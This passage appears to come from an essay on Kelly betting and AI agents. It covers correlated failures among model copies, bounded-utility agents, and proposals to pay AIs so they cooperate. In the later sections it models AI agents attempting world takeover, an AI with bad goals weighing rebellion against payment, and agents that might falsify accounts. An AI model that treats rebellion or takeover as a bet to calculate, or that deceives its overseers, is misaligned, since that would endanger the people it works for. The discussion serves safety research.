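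A bet that looks reckless for an agent may risk only a small part of its owner's wealth. But if an owner with $10,000 gives $100 to each of a hundred agents that each bet everything they have, he is risking all his money, and whether he loses it all depends on whether the agents fail together.

### Do copies fail together?

If an owner divides his money among very many agents, each betting on its own 60% coin, and pools and redivides it after every toss, he is in the same position as a large population with independent risks. His wealth grows by a steady 20% a toss even though every agent stakes everything.

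Now suppose the agents are copies of one model, and in some rounds a shared flaw makes them all lose at once. If each agent stakes a share f of its money, an ordinary round multiplies the owner's wealth by 1 + 0.2f and a shared failure multiplies it by 1 − f. The owner is like a gambler who usually wins 20 cents per dollar staked and occasionally loses the dollar, so the Kelly formula gives the best stake for long-run growth.

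| How often all copies fail at once | Best stake for each copy | Owner's typical growth per round | Rounds until all-in copies have probably lost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 20% | never |
| 1 round in 100 | 94% | 15% | 69 |
| 1 round in 20 | 70% | 6.6% | 14 |
| 1 round in 10 | 40% | 1.8% | 7 |
| 1 round in 6 | 0% | 0% | 4 |

If shared failures are rare, the best policy looks reckless when judged by the risk to any single copy. The owner still has to keep a small reserve, or he will lose everything in the first shared failure. If shared failures happen as often as one round in six, he should not bet at all.

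Copies of one model have the same training and so presumably the same blind spots, but it is hard to say which row of the table describes them. Even different models share some judgments. All five in KellyBench had trouble with newly promoted teams, and the four World Cup assistants mostly picked the same results as most likely. Copies of one model probably share more. But models often agree about favourites because they are right, and neither test measured how often agents lose large sums at the same time.

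Harris's model leaves out shocks that hit every copy of an AI design at once. In the model, the long-run success of a lineage of AIs is the geometric mean, over generations, of the average success within each generation. Each design's success is a fixed number, so good and bad luck average out within a generation. This is the case of independent risks, the most favourable one for risk-takers.

An owner could reduce shared failures by running several unrelated models. Two independent groups were enough to make risk-taking the better policy in the version of Wei Dai's example where two halves pool their offspring. Diversity among AI agents sounds like a safety measure, but it would also let owners take larger risks with each agent.

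### When one win settles the contest

In the race between two million agents, the reckless group held most of the money for about the first 27 tosses. If one of its members could use that lead to end the race, the other group would have no chance to overtake it.

The extreme case is an AI agent that tries to take control of the world. Suppose 100 agents each make one attempt, with a 1% chance of success and ruin otherwise. If the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is above 99.99%. A reckless agent is then likely to end up in control even though almost all the agents that tried were ruined. The chance is lower if people improve their defences after each failure, and only 1% if the agents are copies that succeed or fail together. Even if ruin eventually removes every dangerous agent, the last survivor might do serious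 harm before it fails.

Where no single win is decisive, AI agents may reach the long run sooner than people do because they can bet more often. A Kelly bettor needs about 2,100 tosses to be almost sure of beating a half-Kelly gambler. That would take 175 years for an investor who makes one such bet a month, but three weeks for an agent that makes a hundred a day. However, only independent bets count, and a hundred trades that all depend on the same share index are close to being one bet.

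### Would ruin favour bounded agents instead?

If ruin removes the reckless, one might conclude that the future belongs to agents that want little. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal gives an exact example of such an agent. Its utility from wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This utility rises towards 1 but never reaches it. An agent with $100 has 63% of the utility it could ever have, and one with $500 has 99.3%. Wealth here includes the present value of payments the agent expects to receive.

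To find its stake s on the 60% coin, compare the gain from winning slightly more with the cost of losing slightly more. The two are equal when

0.6 × e^(−0.01(w + s)) = 0.4 × e^(−0.01(w − s)).

The factor e^(−0.01w) cancels from both sides, which leaves e^(0.02s) = 1.5, so s = ln(1.5)/0.02, or about $20. The agent stakes this amount whether it has $1,000 or $1 million.

This makes it a gambler with a fixed stake, so the gambler's ruin formula applies. If it starts with w dollars, its chance of ever going broke is about e^(−0.02w), or about 2 in a billion for $1,000. But it gains only about $4 a toss on average. The table compares its typical wealth with that of a Kelly bettor and of an agent that stakes half its wealth each time.

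| Tosses | Bounded agent, $20 a toss | Kelly bettor, 20% of wealth | Reckless agent, 50% of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,041 | $1,223 | $712 |
| 100 | $1,405 | $7,490 | $33 |
| 500 | $3,027 | $23.6 million | less than a cent |
| 1,000 | $5,055 | $556 billion | less than a cent |

The bounded agent easily beats the reckless one. Against the Kelly bettor, the bounded agent ends up with about one part in 110 million of their combined wealth, although it was never in danger of ruin. It does as well as anyone if success means surviving, as it does when one counts Dutta and Radner's firms, but it loses to an expansionist that never overbets if success means holding resources.

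A bounded agent can also be reckless. A $20 stake is more than the Kelly fraction when the agent has less than about $101, and an agent that starts with $40 and keeps staking $20 has a 44% chance of going broke. Forethought also considers a much milder version of the same attitude, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01. If it judges each toss by itself, this agent wants to stake about $200,000, so it bets everything until it has that much and stakes more than the Kelly fraction until it has about $1 million. If it starts with $1,000, it will probably be broke within two tosses. Its utility also has an upper limit, so whether an agent is bounded matters less than whether the limit is near its present wealth.

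### Why anyone would want such agents

Forethought recommends risk-averse AIs so that AIs with bad goals will be willing to accept a deal, not because risk-averse AIs would win a race for resources. An AI that wants paperclips and expects its developers to modify it or shut it down has little to lose by rebelling. If people pay it for its work and let it spend the money as it likes, subject to checks, it has something to lose.

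Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will really pay it x dollars if it cooperates. For the agent that stakes $20, winning the universe is worth a utility of almost exactly 1, so it cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This holds when x is above about $393, which is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand 98% of the universe.

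Logarithmic utility makes an AI cautious enough to win a growth race, but not enough to deter it from rebelling. Suppose that a failed rebellion or a broken promise would leave such an AI with $1, and that the universe is worth $10³⁰. The AI would demand about a quarter of the universe in exchange for not rebelling. Forethought chose a utility function with an upper limit because, without one, some prize is always large enough to make rebellion attractive.

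An AI can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. One about seven times as risk-averse as the AI in the example would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. And no payment will be enough for an AI that is more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this. They hope to pay weaker AIs for useful work, including research on how to make later AIs safe, before such powerful ones exist. Where nobody can yet judge the quality of that work, they suggest promising to pay later. In the example, a five-year delay would raise the necessary payment from about $393 to about $633.

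They count slow growth as an advantage. An AI that is extremely reluctant to hold risky assets can hardly take over the economy gradually by saving its wages. Its attitude to risk also doesn't change as it gets richer, so a few lucky years would not make it bolder.

Such an AI can still be a good employee even if its own account grows slowly. Thornley and MacAskill compare it to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with his own money but whose bonus makes him bolder with the fund's. Suppose a fund's owner pays the $20 agent $10 times the change in the logarithm of the fund's value, which is about 10 cents for each 1% rise, and fines it at the same rate for each fall. The agent then has a relative risk aversion of 1.1 about the fund's money. On the 60% coin it stakes 18% of the fund, and the fund grows at 99% of the highest possible rate, which is the rate a Kelly bettor would achieve.

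This works for a coin because the owner can see the result of each toss. It would be harder where success takes years to measure or the agent can falsify the accounts. But companies under competitive pressure can have an agent that is both bounded and profitable, as long as they own the money and set its pay.

If agents ever competed for themselves rather than for owners, a bounded agent would have to live on its own $4 a toss. Ruin would remove the agents that bet too much, but not stop a patient agent that always seeks more, reinvests everything and never stakes more than the Kelly fraction.
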